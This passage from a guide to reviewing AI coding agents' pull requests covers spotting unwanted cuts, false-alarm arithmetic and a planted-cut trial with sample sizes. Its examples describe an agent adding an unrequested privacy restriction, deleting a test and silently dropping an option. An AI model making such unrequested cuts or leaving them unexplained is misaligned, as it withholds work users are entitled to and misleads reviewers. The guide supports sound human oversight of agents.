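The early exit in the invented search function fails this test. The issue does not mention search, so the reviewer looks for a threat. The agent's comment mentions personal data but not who might see it. If only logged-in staff can reach the search, and every customer page already shows them the email address, blocking the search hides nothing. The reviewer then asks the agent to remove the early exit and restore the deleted test.

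The lost `--include-archived` option looks worse at first, because the agent gave no reason for removing it. The issue doesn't mention the option either, so the reviewer asks the owner of the export command. Suppose the owner explains that many archived customers have told the company to stop contacting them. Staff could not load the old JSON files into their mailing program, but they can load CSV files, so someone who exported the archived records could easily write to those customers by mistake.

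That is a threat someone can state, and the new feature creates it. The owner decides to drop the option and have a developer handle the rare request for archived records. The reviewer asks for one more sentence in the description, such as "Removes `--include-archived` so that archived customers cannot end up on a mailing list", and approves that part of the change. The agent may have removed the option by accident, but its motive doesn't affect the decision.

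If the owner can't answer straight away, the pull request can usually wait, since the old behaviour stays in place until someone merges the change. But if the threat is real, the old code stays exposed during the wait, so an urgent fix should have its own pull request.

### How many objections will be wrong

Some objections will be mistaken, and how many depends heavily on how common unwanted cuts are. Suppose that 5 of every 100 pull requests contain an unwanted cut, that prompted reviewers catch 46% of those cuts, and that they wrongly object to 10% of the other pull requests. The 46% is the share of instructed reviewers who found the logged password in the experiment by Braz and colleagues. The other two figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured either.

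Reviewers would then catch 5 × 0.46 = 2.3 cuts, miss the other 2.7, and raise 95 × 0.10 = 9.5 false alarms. About one in five of their 11.8 objections would be right.

In general,

share of objections that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of pull requests with an unwanted cut, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

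| Assumptions, per 100 pull requests | Cuts caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 with cuts | 2.3 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 1 with a cut | 0.5 | 9.9 | 4% |
| 20 with cuts | 9.2 | 8.0 | 53% |
| 5 with cuts, false-alarm rate of 5% | 2.3 | 4.8 | 33% |
| 5 with cuts, catch rate of 100% | 5.0 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 5 with cuts, automated check first | 1.8 | 1.9 | 49% |

Halving the false-alarm rate raises the share of objections that are correct about as much as catching every cut would. When cuts are rare, most false alarms come from the many pull requests with no cuts. This is the main reason to make reviewers look for a stated threat before they object.

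The last row assumes that software flags 80% of the pull requests with cuts and 20% of the others, and that reviewers use the checklist only on the flagged ones. They would read 23 pull requests, four of which have cuts. About half their objections would be right, but they would catch fewer cuts overall because the software misses one of the five pull requests with cuts.

That row is probably too favourable. Software that looks for lost options or old tests that now fail will flag many legitimate removals, and reviewers may wrongly object to those more often than to ordinary changes. If the false-alarm rate among flagged pull requests were 20%, only a third of the objections would be right. But reviewers might catch more than 46% of the cuts if the software pointed to the affected line.

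One correct objection in five may still be acceptable if objections take little time to resolve. Suppose a false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve and the six questions take four minutes per pull request. For 100 pull requests, the false alarms take 95 minutes and the questions take 400. That is about three and a half hours for each cut caught, most of it spent on pull requests where the reviewer raises no objection. A team can reduce that time by skipping questions that don't apply, such as the one about tests when no test has changed.

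Reviewers would have found some of the cuts without the questions, so the checklist takes more effort per additional catch than per catch overall. The team needs a comparison group to estimate how many cuts reviewers would have found anyway.

### A trial with planted cuts

In the trial, some reviewers work as usual while others use the six questions, and the team counts how many planted cuts each group finds. Conroy and colleagues recommend measuring performance before introducing a checklist, and the group without the questions provides that baseline.

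The trial needs consent from the reviewers and the people responsible for the pull requests. Braz and colleagues told participants that the study was about improving code review, asked for consent, and revealed the faults only at the end. A team that plants cuts in its colleagues' ordinary work should also warn them that some changes will contain planted faults, without saying what kind. That warning may make everyone more alert, so both groups' catch rates could be higher than in daily work.

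The safest method is to plant the cuts in copies of real pull requests, in a repository from which nobody can merge into the product. If the team uses live pull requests instead, a coordinator should keep a private list of the planted cuts and block each merge until the cut is removed. The coordinator then compares the code line by line with the agent's original version and reruns the tests. Someone also reviews the clean pull request in the normal way.

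The planted cuts should take several forms, including a missing feature that leaves no trace in the diff. Two developers who are not taking part should confirm that each cut is a real loss and that the tests still pass. Braz and colleagues had two security engineers try the review first, then ran 13 pilots, partly to see how often people found the faults. Pilots matter here because a cut that everyone finds, or nobody finds, cannot show a difference between the groups.

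The trial also needs pull requests without unwanted cuts, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score. Some of these should contain legitimate restrictions that look like unwanted cuts, such as a length limit that matches the database, with the reason in the description. Objections to legitimate restrictions are probably more common in the trial than in real work, so the team should count them separately from objections to ordinary changes.

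The coordinator randomly assigns each person to one group for the whole trial. Assigning each review separately would not work, because someone who has used the questions once will remember them in the next review without them. Random assignment can produce uneven groups. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues began with groups of 30, 24 and 16 people. A small team could pair reviewers of similar experience and randomly assign one of each pair to each group.

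Everyone should have the same time limit, perhaps 15 minutes per pull request, including the time the prompted group spends answering the questions. Otherwise, prompted reviewers might do better only because they spent longer. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, longer reviews were associated with finding the logged password. Conroy and colleagues also cite research in which faster checks were less accurate, so the limit should match the time reviewers usually have.

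Reviews should also happen during normal working hours. In the experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, 39 of the 67 developers had already worked more than eight hours that day, which may partly explain the low scores.

The team needs a strict definition of a catch. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues counted a comment only if it was in the right place and could make a reader aware of the fault. A complaint about formatting on the same line did not count. Two researchers scored batches of comments independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. When the fault is a missing feature, a comment that names the missing behaviour can count wherever it appears. The scorers should not know which group wrote a comment.

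Before the trial starts, the team should write down its main measure and how it will treat unfinished reviews. A sensible rule is to count a review that runs out of time as a miss. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment by Braz and colleagues, 357 did not finish it, and the researchers excluded them. If the six questions cause more people to give up, excluding them would make the questions look better than they are.

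### How many reviews the trial needs

To tell a catch rate of 20% from one of 50%, a team needs about 39 independent reviews of planted cuts in each group. This gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. It also uses the 5% significance level, which limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The standard formula for the number of reviews per group is

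*n* = (1.96 × √[2*m*(1 − *m*)] + 0.84 × √[*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)])² / (*b* − *a*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two catch rates and *m* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The square roots reflect how much the results would vary by chance, first if the groups really had the same catch rate and then if they had different ones.

With *a* = 0.20, *b* = 0.50 and *m* = 0.35, the top of the fraction is (1.322 + 0.538)², or about 3.46. The bottom is 0.30², or 0.09. Dividing gives 38.4, which rounds up to 39. The formula is approximate, and a common correction for small samples raises the answer to 45.

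Detecting a smaller difference takes far more reviews because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling 20% from 35% takes about 138 reviews per group. It is therefore hard to test whether six questions work better than one clear instruction, because the difference may well be small. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues calculated that they needed 66 people in total, but they compared average scores in three groups and assumed a medium-sized effect.

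The 39 reviews must be independent, which in practice means giving each reviewer only one planted cut. A second result from the same person adds less information than a result from someone new, because someone who finds one cut is more likely to find the next.

Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the number of reviews by

1 + (*r* − 1) × *k*

where *r* is the number of reviews per person and *k* measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (always the same). Suppose each person reviews three planted cuts and *k* is 0.3, an assumed value. The multiplier is 1.6, so each group needs 63 reviews from 21 people. If 13 people did three reviews each, their 39 reviews would be worth only about 24 independent ones.

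Repeated reviews still reduce the number of people needed across both groups from 78 to 42. At 15 minutes each, the 126 reviews of planted cuts would take 31.5 hours, not counting reviews of pull requests without cuts.

Reviews of the same planted cut also tend to have similar results, because some cuts are easier to find than others. If everyone reviewed the stubbed delete function, the team would learn whether the questions help people find that stub, but little about whether they help people notice missing emails. The result is more general if the team uses several cuts and gives each one to both groups equally often.

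Even a trial of this size would measure false alarms poorly. If 39 prompted reviewers each read one pull request without an unwanted cut and four of them objected, the estimated false alarm rate would be about 10%, with a 95% range of 4% to 24%. With 5 cuts per 100 pull requests and a catch rate of 46%, the share of objections that are correct could be anywhere from 9% to 38%. Reviews of pull requests without cuts are easier to collect because the team can use its ordinary work, as long as someone later checks whether each objection was right.

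Few teams have 42 reviewers, and a smaller trial can show a large difference by chance. If each reviewer gets one planted cut, two of ten might catch it in the plain group and five of ten in the prompted group. A difference at least that large would occur in about 35% of such trials even if the questions had no effect. Several teams could combine their results if they used the same planted cuts, time limit and scoring rules. A single small team can still run the exercise as a pilot to find out how long the questions take and which ones reviewers leave blank.
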